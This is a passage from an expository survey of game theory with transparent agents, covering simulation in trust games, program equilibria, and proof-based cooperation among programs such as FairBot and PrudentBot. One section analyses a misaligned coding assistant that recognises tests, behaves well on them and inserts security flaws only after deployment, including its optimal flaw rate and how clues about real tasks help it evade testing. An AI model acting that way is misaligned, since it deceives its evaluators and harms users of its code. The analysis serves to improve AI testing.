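The trust game belongs to a class that Kovařík and colleagues call generalised trust games, in which the only obstacle to cooperation is that the controller cannot trust the agent. If the agent could bind itself to an action in advance, its best choice would leave both players better off than any equilibrium of the original game. Kovařík and colleagues proved that, except in certain games with tied payoffs, letting the controller simulate the agent adds an equilibrium that is better for both players than any they had before, provided that simulating reduces the controller's payoff by a small enough amount.

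If the players' interests are directly opposed, simulation can help only the simulator. For example, a player who has to guess the number the other has picked would like to know it in advance.

In other games, simulation can hurt the controller. In the following game, the controller chooses the row, the agent chooses the column, and the controller's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
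| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the agent prefers Left whatever the controller does, so the controller plays Down and gets 2. If simulation is free, there is a second equilibrium in which the agent chooses Right because it expects the controller to discover this and respond with Up. The agent then gets 2 and the controller gets 1. Simulating lets the agent move first, so the controller can end up worse off even though simulating is optional.

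Simulation can also leave both players worse off. In an example by Kovařík and colleagues, one player invites another to join a startup that will earn each of them 100. The second player then puts the money in an account with a four-letter password. If the first player guesses the password and steals the money, the first player gets 200 and the second gets −10. If the guess is wrong, the first player goes to jail and gets −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so a guess would almost certainly fail, and the two cooperate. But if the first player can easily simulate the second, it can learn the password and steal the money. The second player expects this and refuses to join, so neither earns the 100.

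In some games, both players do best when checking the agent has an intermediate cost. This can happen when either player can opt out, the controller would be treated unfairly without checks, and the agent would be treated unfairly under constant checks.

Kovařík and colleagues proved that determining whether simulation will help is co-NP-hard, which means that no efficient method that works for every game is known or expected. But they also found an efficient method for games whose payoffs contain no coincidences such as ties. If simulation uses few enough resources, this method finds all the equilibria of such a game in time proportional to the size of its payoff table.

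### Agents that randomise unpredictably

If an agent uses randomness that the controller cannot reproduce, simulation reveals the probabilities of the agent's actions but not which action it will take. For example, if an agent plays rock-paper-scissors at random, the controller learns only that each move has a probability of one third. But if the agent's owner picks at random among a program that always plays rock, one that always plays paper, and one that always plays scissors, simulating the chosen program reveals the move.

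This difference removes the benefit of simulation in the trust game above. Suppose the agent's program honours the trust with probability h. After simulating it, the controller expects h − (1 − h) = 2h − 1 from trusting the agent, so it does so if h is at least ½. The agent then expects h + 2(1 − h) = 2 − h. The agent's owner therefore lowers h to ½, which raises the agent's payoff to 1.5 and leaves the controller with 0, minus the cost of the simulation. The controller therefore has no reason to simulate, and without simulation it declines to trust the agent, as before.

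Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues proved that in any game where the agent sees the controller's move before acting, this kind of simulation cannot make both players better off. They assume that after simulating the agent, the controller chooses whatever is best for it at that point. A controller that could commit in advance to simulating every program and refusing any with h below 0.9 would do better, because the agent's owner would set h to 0.9 and the controller would get 0.8 − c.

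Without such a commitment, the controller can still benefit if it has the option of trusting the agent only partly. In an example from the same paper, an investor can trust a robot fully, trust it partly or walk out. The robot cannot tell full trust from partial trust. Payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with the investor's listed first.

| | Investor trusts fully | Investor trusts partly | Investor walks out |
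|---|---|---|---|
| Robot cooperates | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Robot defects | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

An investor who has simulated the robot switches from full to partial trust if the robot cooperates less than about 88.2% of the time. The robot's owner loses more from this switch than they gain from the extra defections. At about 88.2% cooperation, full trust is worth about 5.9 to the investor, which exceeds a simulation cost of 2.

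The payoffs follow from the same kind of indifference conditions as before. In equilibrium, the owner submits an always-defecting robot 8% of the time and the 88.2% robot otherwise. The investor simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise gives partial trust. The investor averages about 3.4 and the owner about 17.2, whereas both would get 0 without simulation.

Unpredictable randomness can even be an advantage. In the startup example, if the second player picked a password at random, simulation would not reveal it, so the money would be safe and the two could cooperate.

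### Agents that may know they are being tested

A test before deployment is a simulation in which the agent acts on a made-up case. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, examine what happens if the agent can sometimes recognise the test. In their example, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 test tasks, then uses it for 10,000 real ones if the company finds no deliberate security flaws in the test work. The company initially thinks there is an even chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning it wants to insert flaws in the real tasks.

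If a misaligned assistant inserted a flaw in 1% of tasks, whether or not they were tests, it would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Passing would then be strong evidence of safety. But if the assistant can always recognise a test, it can behave well in all 1,000 tests and insert flaws in all 10,000 real tasks. The controller then can't use the test results to predict what the assistant will do after deployment.

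Now suppose that it cannot tell tests from real tasks and does not remember earlier ones. It has to choose a single probability p of inserting a flaw. If it cares only about how many flaws it inserts after deployment, it maximises

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p.

A higher p means more flaws if the company deploys the assistant, but also a greater risk of failing a test. The assistant's best choice is p = 1/1001. It then has about a 37% chance of passing and, if it passes, inserts about 10 flaws in the 10,000 real tasks. The tests catch most misaligned assistants and also restrain those that get through. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) calls these two effects screening and disciplining. It studies a principal that cannot punish an AI system or restrict its options, but can commit to a way of testing the system and hide whether a task is real.

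The restraint is stronger if the assistant also values deployment for other reasons. Under Kovařík and colleagues' formula, if completing a real task honestly is worth even a thousandth as much to the assistant as inserting a flaw, its best choice is never to insert one.

Rare clues that a task is real can remove much of this benefit. Suppose that 1% of real tasks contain something that could never appear in a test, and that nothing marks a test as a test. The assistant can then behave well unless it sees such a clue. It passes every test, however many the controller runs, and inserts about 100 flaws after deployment, as many as the assistant with the fixed 1% rate would have inserted. By the same calculation, the assistant does best to wait for a clue even if only one real task in 1,000 contains one.

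If the clues appear only in the tests, and in nearly all of them, a task without clues is probably real, so the assistant may insert a flaw whenever a task looks ordinary. More tests help here, because they make it more likely that one will look ordinary and catch the assistant. In either case, the company can act only on flaws it recognises, so testing is less effective against an assistant that can disguise its flaws as honest mistakes.

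None of these calculations requires the agent to reason about the tests. Kovařík and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers tried to weed out fast-replicating digital organisms by measuring how quickly they replicated in test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly the rest of the time. A controller that repeatedly selects agents for passing the same test may therefore end up with agents that recognise it, even if nobody intended this.

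Before running more tests, a controller should therefore look for signs an agent could use to tell that it has been deployed. It can make the tests more realistic, or it can restrict the real tasks to ones that resemble the tests, which limits what it can use the agent for. More capable agents may be better at spotting the remaining differences, but they may also help build more realistic tests. Kovařík and colleagues regard it as an open question which effect will be stronger.

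## What changes when each program can read the other?

A controller that reads its agent's code still has to convince the agent that it will keep its own commitments. It can do this by submitting a program that contains the commitment and letting the agent read it. The agent can commit in the same way. This puts the two in equal positions, so theorists usually call them both players.

### The program game

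Take a base game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the corresponding *program game*, each player submits a program instead of an action. A computer runs the first player's program, p, with the text of the second player's program, q, as input, and runs q with the text of p as input. Each program outputs an action, or a probability for each action. If u₁ is the first player's payoff function in the base game, that player's payoff in the program game is

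U₁(p, q) = u₁(p(q), q(p)),

where p(q) is what p outputs after reading q. The second player's payoff, U₂(p, q), works the same way. The pair (p, q) is a *program equilibrium* if no other program p′ makes U₁(p′, q) greater than U₁(p, q), and no other program q′ makes U₂(p, q′) greater than U₂(p, q). The term comes from Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, who noted that a program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs.

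The definition requires both programs to stop, since p(q) otherwise has no value. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gave every program a time limit. Tennenholtz allowed only programs without loops, which always stop. The basic results still hold under this restriction, because the programs only have to compare two texts. In 1998 the economist Ariel Rubinstein instead gave each player a default action to take if its program runs forever. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* allows programs of any kind but reduces a player's payoff according to the computing time used.

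### A program that cooperates with its copy

Howard wanted to clarify an argument Anatol Rapoport made in 1966, that two completely rational players who know they are in the same situation will reach the same decision, so each should cooperate. The argument raises awkward questions about free will and about whether a choice can influence the past. Howard avoided them by replacing the rational players with programs. He took the idea of players who can read each other's code from Ken Binmore. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) points out that Binmore himself considered cooperation in this game irrational.

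Howard's program cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. He called it MIRROR, but Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot, and that name has caught on. Preston McAfee had already found the same result in an unpublished 1984 article, which Howard discovered only just before his own paper went to press.

CliqueBot needs to know its own text. In Tennenholtz's version this is easy, because each program receives both texts as input. Howard's program receives only the opponent's text, so it seems to need a complete copy of itself inside itself, which is impossible because the copy would have to be shorter than the program. The solution is to store only part of the text and reconstruct the rest. For example, the instructions could be:

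*Take the passage in quotation marks below. Write it out once without the marks and once with them. If the opponent's text matches the result, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The program consists of these instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. A computer that carries them out writes the instructions and then the instructions in quotation marks, which is the program's own text. If the instructions are 200 characters long, the whole program has 402 characters but stores only 200 of them as a copy. Howard gave an algorithm of this type in English and a 37-line version in BASIC. This technique is called *quining*. Kleene's recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation, guarantees that a program can do anything with its own text that a computer could do with text supplied from outside. Nakayama's *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's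 Dilemma* uses a theorem of this kind, rather than an explicit program, to prove that self-recognising players exist.

Now suppose that the second player submits CliqueBot. With the standard payoffs, the first player's options include the following.

| First player's program | Its action | CliqueBot's action | First player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 |
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | −1 |
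| Always defect | Defect | Defect | 0 |
| Cooperate with probability ½ | Random | Defect | −0.5 |

CliqueBot defects against any program other than CliqueBot. If that program cooperates with probability x, it gets −x, which is at most 0. Each player gets 2 when both submit CliqueBot, so neither has a reason to switch, and two copies of CliqueBot are a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium, because no program can get more than 0 against an opponent that always defects.

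This is consistent with defection being dominant in the base game, where defecting gains a player 1 if the other player's action stays the same. In the program game, the other player's program stays the same, but its action depends on the text it reads. If the first player replaces CliqueBot with a program that always defects, it gains 1 by not cooperating but loses 3 because the opponent now defects too, so its payoff falls from 2 to 0. To get 3, the first player would have to show the opponent one program and run another. Both texts exist before either program runs, so no choice influences the past.

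Howard imagined a tournament with five copies of CliqueBot and five programs that always defect, in which each program plays every other once. With the standard payoffs, each defector gets 0. Each CliqueBot gets 2 from each of the four other copies and 0 from the defectors, for a total of 8.

Howard argued that two programs could share the part that decides how to play the Prisoner's Dilemma and differ in everything else. This was his answer to the objection that two identical programs are really one player and so face no dilemma. He also described a pair of programs, P and Q, that cooperate with each other although neither cooperates with its own copy. P and Q recognise each other by the same technique that CliqueBot uses to recognise itself.

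### From one equilibrium to a folk theorem

Rubinstein asked whether a program can always choose the best response to its opponent's action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that always defects does this. Two such programs get 0 each, while two CliqueBots get 2 each by cooperating, even though defecting is the best response to cooperation. In games without a dominant action, the answer can depend on the default actions, which are used when a program fails to stop. Rubinstein showed that if these actions form a Nash equilibrium, each player has a program that always chooses a best response. He also had an early two-player version of the general result that Tennenholtz published in 2004.

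Tennenholtz's result is a *folk theorem*. Folk theorems were originally about repeated games, where players can punish a defection in later rounds. They show that every feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least its minimax value, the payoff it can secure even when the others try to minimize it. In a program game, players can punish a deviation in the same round, because their programs detect it before anyone acts.

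Suppose two players want to play the strategies s₁ and s₂, which may be mixed, and that these give each player at least its minimax value. Let m₁ be a strategy with which the first player holds the second to its minimax value, and let m₂ be one with which the second holds the first to its own. The proof then has three steps:

1. The players agree on a single text that contains all four strategies. It tells the computer to compare the two submitted programs. If they are identical, the program outputs s₁ when it runs for the first player and s₂ when it runs for the second. If they differ, it outputs m₁ or m₂ instead.
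2. If both players submit this text, the comparison succeeds, and they play s₁ and s₂ as intended.
3. If the first player submits anything else, the comparison fails and the second player's program outputs m₂. Whatever the first player's program does, it gets no more than its minimax value, so the deviation gains nothing. The same argument applies to the second player.

The agreed programs are therefore an equilibrium. CliqueBot is the special case in which the players agree to cooperate and punish by defecting.

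The converse also holds for two players. No program equilibrium can give a player less than its minimax value, because each player has a mixed strategy that secures that value against every strategy of the other. A player who was getting less could submit a program that always uses this strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that program always defects and secures 0.

Tennenholtz's construction works for any number of players. Each program checks the others in turn, and its text contains a joint punishment for each possible deviator. This deters any player from deviating alone, but two players who change their programs together might still gain. Barasz and colleagues mention that Monderer and Tennenholtz later studied how to protect cooperation against such coalitions.

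The theorem also covers very unequal outcomes. If the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates half the time, they get 0.5 and 2.5. Both payoffs are above the minimax value of 0, so the three steps above turn this arrangement into an equilibrium. The first player would get 1.5 by defecting if the opponent still cooperated half the time. But a program that defects has a different text, so the opponent's program would always defect, and the first player would get 0 instead of 0.5. Cooperating is still better for the first player even if the second cooperates only 34% of the time, which gives them 0.02 and 2.66.

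### Commitments that refer to each other

Institutions can make conditional commitments too, but these can be circular. If one company promises to do whatever its competitor does, and the competitor promises to do the opposite of what the first company does, no pair of actions can keep both promises. If each company promises to do what the other does, they can keep their promises by both cooperating or by both defecting, so the promises do not determine which they will do.

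*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) avoids such circularities with a model of *commitment devices*. Each player chooses a device, and a response function determines what that device does against each device the other player could choose. Because the response depends on which device the other player has chosen, nobody has to work out first what that device will do, and every pair of devices leads to one definite result. CliqueBot corresponds to a device that cooperates with its counterpart and defects against any other device.

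Kalai and colleagues proved that in a two-player game, simple commitment devices are enough to reach every feasible outcome that gives each player at least its minimax value. All these outcomes are equilibria of one commitment game, so the players do not need a different set of devices for each. Commitment is voluntary, because either player can decline to use a device and play the base game as usual, though in the Prisoner's Dilemma the other player's device may then defect. The devices do not depend on any programming language, whereas Tennenholtz invented a special language for his programs, which Critch and colleagues regard as a shortcoming of his approach.

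The model of Kalai and colleagues also lets players coordinate on a shared random result. The devices do not randomise, but the players can choose their devices at random. Tennenholtz's programs can randomise when they run, but they cannot coordinate in this way because they do so independently.

For example, two programs may have to agree on a time to use the same machine. If both choose the morning, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both choose the afternoon, the payoffs are reversed, and if they choose different times, neither gets anything. If they let a coin that both can see decide the time, each gets 1.5 on average. If they randomise independently, they often choose different times, and the highest average they can both get is 0.75.

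Instead of using a coin, each player can pick at random between two devices, labelled 0 and 1. If the labels match, the devices choose the morning, and otherwise they choose the afternoon. If one player picks each label with equal probability, the chance of a match is ½ whichever label the other picks, so neither can tilt the result in its own favour. If a player submits any other device, or none at all, the opponent's device chooses the time its own player prefers. The deviating player then gets a payoff of at most 1, so neither has a reason to deviate. Tennenholtz had suggested mixtures of programs for further study.

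Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes (2012) dealt with circularity differently, by writing contracts as formulas of arithmetic. Every formula has a code number, and a contract specifies what its owner will do for each code number the other contract might have. Two contracts can then refer to each other without containing each other's full text. As in CliqueBot, neither has to predict what the other's text will lead to. Their framework also covers players with private information.

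*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the idea from actions to information by letting a player use a device that reveals what the player knows only under certain conditions. The paper gives examples in which this conditional disclosure leads to an outcome that wastes no possible gains, while the option of unconditional disclosure does not.

### Why exact matching is fragile

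If one of two players adds a comment to CliqueBot, the texts no longer match and the programs stop cooperating. Howard noticed this problem himself. A programmer can insert a few spaces into his program and update the stored copy to match, which produces a new program that recognises itself but not the original. In a tournament of ten identical copies, each would get 18 with the standard payoffs. If five of them had an extra space, each of the ten would get only 8.

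A careless edit can be even worse. Suppose someone adds a comment to the instructions in the example above but forgets to update the quoted passage. The edited program still reconstructs the original text, so it cooperates with the original. The edited text differs from the original's own, so the original defects and gets 3, while the edited program gets −1. The two programs follow the same rule, and two copies of the edited one would defect against each other. Nakayama proved that every self-recognising program has such self-sacrificing counterparts, because no program can recognise every program that behaves as it does.

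Removing spaces and comments before the comparison would solve the simplest cases. Nakayama's "kin-recognition" player generalises this by cooperating with every program that shares an ancestor with it. For example, a family could include all the programs made by adding redundant instructions to the same original. A family can be infinitely large, but members of different families still defect against each other. A program can't fully solve this problem by checking whether its opponent behaves the same as it does, because Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide this in every case.

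A player could also attach a list of other programs to cooperate with. Barasz and colleagues object that this only moves the problem to the people who write the list. Those people have to work out in advance which programs deserve cooperation and make sure that these will cooperate with the new program once the list has been added to it.

Howard found another option for programs with unequal computing power, which he called TAT-FOR-TAT. A program on a fast computer may have time to work out what a slower opponent will do against it, and then make the same move. A slower program that knows it faces TAT-FOR-TAT gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it should cooperate, whatever its text looks like. In Howard's tournament, fast programs of this type get all the slower ones to cooperate, while slower programs of different types still defect against one another. The method depends on one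 side being faster, because two programs that try to predict each other can both run out of time.

Barasz and colleagues solved the problem for programs of equal standing with FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove its opponent will cooperate with it. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) proposed a program that usually simulates its opponent instead. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and study simulation as a more robust alternative. Both approaches make cooperation depend on what the opponent does, so adding a comment to its code doesn't prevent cooperation.

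### What the folk theorem leaves open

The theorem allows so many outcomes that it predicts very little. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has a single equilibrium. In the program game, any pair of cooperation probabilities can be an equilibrium if it gives both players at least 0, and two thirds of all possible pairs do. A player's payoff can be anything from 0 to about 2.67, so the theorem rules out exploitation but doesn't predict whether the players will cooperate or on what terms. If each player submits a program that demands the better deal for itself, the two texts differ and both players get 0.

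Howard offered a partial answer based on evolution. If nearly all programs in a population always defect, a few CliqueBots can spread because they do as well as the others against defectors and better against each other. Once nearly all programs are CliqueBots, they defect against any small group of newcomers, which then dies out. Nakayama likewise found that the self-recognising program is the only stable choice in this sense when the alternatives are always cooperating and always defecting.

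But the argument does not single out equal cooperation. A population of programs could instead use the unequal arrangement described above, with the roles assigned at random. Each program would then get 0.5 or 2.5 with equal probability, an average of 1.5. CliqueBots in this population would get 2 from each other but 0 from everyone else. If they made up less than three sevenths of the population, they would do worse than the others on average and die out, although everyone would be better off if they took over.

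Critch and colleagues have a more basic doubt about using equilibria to predict behaviour. They argue that if designers cannot foresee how two given programs will play against each other, it makes little sense to assume that the designers have reached an equilibrium. This problem arises for the more flexible programs that overcome CliqueBot's fragility, but not for CliqueBot itself, because anyone can see what it will do. The flexible programs also still leave more than one equilibrium, since two programs that always defect remain in equilibrium whatever other programs are available.

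## Can programs that are not copies of each other cooperate?

Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot can cooperate with programs whose text differs from its own. It cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. The opponent's text matters only because it determines what the opponent does. Barasz and colleagues studied FairBot at a 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

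### Proofs about proofs

A *formal system* consists of axioms, which are sentences in an exact notation, and rules for deriving further sentences from them. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can check it. Barasz and colleagues use Peano arithmetic, or PA, whose axioms describe the whole numbers. Any program's text can be encoded as a number, and running the program amounts to a calculation with numbers. PA can therefore express the statement that one program cooperates with another. If the program outputs "cooperate", PA contains a proof of this that retraces the run.

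The notation PA ⊢ φ means that PA proves the sentence φ. Proofs have code numbers too, so there is also a sentence of arithmetic stating that some number is the code of a PA proof of φ. Logicians write this sentence as □φ. As Levine explains, PA can use □φ inside its own proofs, whereas PA ⊢ φ is a claim that we make about PA from outside. PA can reason about its own proofs with three rules:

- If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ, because PA can check any proof that exists.
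- PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), because a proof of "if φ, then ψ" and a proof of φ together give a proof of ψ.
- PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ, because PA can also prove that it can check its proofs.

A system is *sound* if everything it proves is true, so that □φ → φ holds for every sentence φ. It is *consistent* if it does not prove a contradiction, or ¬□⊥ in symbols, where ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Every sound system is consistent. Mathematicians generally believe that PA is sound, but PA itself can rarely prove □φ → φ. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 exactly when it can. *Löb's theorem* states:

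If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

PA can therefore prove "if PA proves φ, then φ" (□φ → φ) only if it can prove φ itself. If φ is a contradiction, □φ → φ means that PA is consistent, so PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. A technique like the one that gives CliqueBot access to its own text produces a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to □ψ → φ, or "if ψ is provable, then φ is true". Suppose that PA proves □φ → φ. It can then prove each of the following lines:

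1. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), because ψ implies □ψ → φ.
2. □ψ → □φ, because a proof of ψ also yields a proof of □ψ, and the two together yield a proof of φ.
3. □ψ → φ, by the assumption that □φ → φ.
4. ψ, because line 3 is equivalent to ψ.
5. □ψ, because PA has now proved ψ.
6. φ, from lines 3 and 5.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

At first sight, two FairBots seem unable to reach a decision, because each one's choice depends on whether it can prove that the other cooperates. Mutual defection also looks possible, since both would defect if neither proof existed.

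Löb's theorem rules this out. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. PA can prove each of these lines:

1. □B → A and □A → B, by the definition of FairBot.
2. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof that both cooperate yields a proof for each of them.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

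There is therefore a proof that both programs cooperate. Each program's search finds the part of the proof it needs, so both cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft. Levine writes that Duclaux and colleagues have since formalised proof-based cooperation in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

The argument doesn't depend on the two programs having the same text. They can be written in different programming languages and even use different formal systems, as long as both systems can prove everything that PA can. But whether the programs cooperate does depend on what they try to prove. If each program defects when it proves that its opponent defects, and cooperates otherwise, the same four lines with "defects" in place of "cooperates" show that they defect against each other.

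In most of their proofs, Barasz and colleagues let a program search through proofs of any length, and they count a search that never succeeds as defection. A real program has to stop at some maximum length. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for this case.

### Why FairBot is unexploitable

FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. If PA is sound, the opponent then does cooperate, so FairBot never gets −1, the standard payoff for cooperating with a defector. An opponent can get at most 2 against FairBot, and it gets 2 by provably cooperating, so two FairBots are a program equilibrium.

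Consistency would not be enough for this argument. Suppose we add the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA. The new system is still consistent, because PA cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose also that the opponent searches for a contradiction in PA and cooperates only if it finds one. The new system proves that the search succeeds, so a FairBot based on this system cooperates. But the search never succeeds, and the FairBot gets −1. Barasz and colleagues point out that a FairBot based on this unsound system still cooperates with one based on a sound system. A controller that sees two such programs cooperate therefore can't conclude that both reason correctly.

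FairBot also relies on a perfectly reliable exchange of code, which Barasz and colleagues name as the most artificial feature of the model.

### A program that also defects against unconditional cooperators

PA easily proves that CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, will cooperate with FairBot. FairBot therefore cooperates as well and gets 2, although it could safely get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues see this as a mistake, though one could regard it as fair treatment. They imagine a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. The payoffs can form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays the part of CooperateBot, yet nobody would infect their friends in return for the virus not mutating. The virus would behave the same way whatever the person did, so the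 person gains nothing by cooperating. Barasz and colleagues accept that negotiating with a virus might make sense if it could predict its host's behaviour.

They therefore propose PrudentBot, which cooperates with an opponent only if both of these proofs exist:

- a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot
- a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

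PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs it to cooperate with FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot therefore requires proving that PA is consistent, which PA+1 can do but PA cannot. If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, it would defect against FairBot and against its own copy.

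FairBot passes the stronger second check, and PA can prove that it does. PrudentBot and FairBot then each cooperate exactly when PA proves that the other cooperates. The same condition holds between two FairBots, and Löb's theorem again leads to cooperation. Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason. CooperateBot fails the second check because it cooperates with DefectBot.

The table shows the payoffs when each program in the left column plays each program in the top row, with the left program's payoff listed first.

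| | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| PrudentBot | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |
| CooperateBot | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| DefectBot | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against all four programs and better against CooperateBot. Like FairBot, it is unexploitable because it cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates.

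PrudentBot can still fail to cooperate with some good partners. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 also defects against DefectBot, but proving this requires the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 cannot prove. PrudentBot therefore defects against this FairBot. PrudentBot's designer can fix this without making it exploitable by using a still stronger proof system for the second check.

### Calculating the outcome without searching for proofs

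FairBot and PrudentBot are examples of what Barasz and colleagues call *modal agents*, after modal logic, the branch of logic that deals with operators such as □. A modal agent bases its choice only on what is provable about how its opponent acts towards it and towards certain simpler modal agents. If X is the opponent, the two programs follow these formulas:

- FairBot cooperates ↔ □(X cooperates with FairBot)
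- PrudentBot cooperates ↔ □(X cooperates with PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → X defects against DefectBot)

The last part of PrudentBot's formula expresses a proof in PA+1 as a proof in PA that assumes PA is consistent.

In both formulas, every statement about the opponent's behaviour is inside a □. A theorem of provability logic guarantees that such formulas have exactly one solution. For example, two programs that each cooperate if the other provably cooperates must both cooperate. If one of them instead cooperates unless the other provably cooperates, that program cooperates and the other defects. Programs that refer directly to each other's actions, without the □, can fail to determine what happens, like the two companies with circular promises. Barasz and colleagues mention an earlier approach to program games that looked for mutually consistent actions and often found several solutions or none.

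A computer can find the solution by working through numbered levels, starting at 0. At each level, □φ is true if φ is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so □φ is always true there. The outcome eventually stops changing from one level to the next, and the programs act according to that stable outcome.

| Program and opponent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
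| FairBot against FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| FairBot against DefectBot | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |

For example, FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0 because every statement of the form □φ is true there. From level 1 on, FairBot defects, because it cooperates only if DefectBot cooperated at every lower level, and DefectBot never cooperates. Level 0 represents the case where PA is inconsistent and so proves everything. Level 1 rules out an inconsistency in PA, level 2 rules out one in PA+1, and so on. If all these systems are consistent, the action each program settles on is the one it actually takes.

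Two of the researchers wrote a program that performs such calculations and used it to check the paper's results. The calculations need only the formulas, not the program texts. Modal agents also treat two opponents alike if PA can prove that the opponents always behave the same way. CliqueBot treats an exact copy of itself differently from an equivalent program with an extra comment, so it is not a modal agent.

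PrudentBot's formula refers to a third program, DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent needs something like this to provably cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot. Suppose a modal agent's choice depends only on how the opponent acts towards it, and the agent provably cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then provably cooperates in return, just as CooperateBot does. The agent cannot distinguish the two, so it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

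### Why no program is best against every opponent

For any program, somebody can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with every other program, so no program can get the highest possible payoff against every opponent. An opponent that singles out one program's text in this way is not a modal agent. However, Barasz and colleagues also found several obstacles to PrudentBot being the best modal agent even when its opponents are all modal agents.

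If two modal agents behave differently towards some modal agent, there is another modal agent that cooperates with one of the two and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets a payoff of 2 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot get 0. Even if a program does well against most opponents, there is always a possible opponent that defects against it because of the behavior that helps it against the others.

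Some opponents are too difficult to predict, such as WaitFairBot, a family of programs numbered by K. Let PA+K be PA with consistency axioms added K times. Each WaitFairBot cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. PA+K is consistent, but it cannot prove that it is. FairBot therefore never finds a proof that WaitFairBot cooperates, and both programs defect. Barasz and colleagues state, without giving the full proof, that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough.

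Restricting the opponents to modal agents can also hide a weakness. JustBot cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. It behaves like FairBot against modal agents, so no modal agent can exploit it. But if a program cooperates only with FairBot's exact text, JustBot cooperates with it and it defects, so the program gets 3 and JustBot gets −1.

Barasz and colleagues still think PrudentBot is good enough against the modal agents one might expect to meet, because programs such as TrollBot are unlikely to arise naturally. They don't have a precise argument for this and leave open whether some weaker definition of the best program makes sense. In other games, several outcomes may be good for both players. Programs like FairBot then turn the choice among them into a bargaining problem, which the theory does not solve.

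### A shorter route to cooperation

Löb's theorem is easy to apply to FairBot, but its own proof uses the artificial sentence ψ. Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* (2023) avoids this sentence with a lemma by James Payor. It concerns a group of any size. Let x be the statement that everyone in the group cooperates. In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch calls the group trustworthy if □x → x, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, then it will. Suppose that each member cooperates if it can prove that the group is trustworthy in this sense. PA then proves that □(□x → x) → x, and *Payor's lemma* states:

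If PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

PA can prove each line of the following argument, in which "verifiably" means "provably in PA".

| Line | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | If it verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy. |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | If it is verifiably trustworthy, it cooperates. |
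| 4 | □x → x | The group is trustworthy. |
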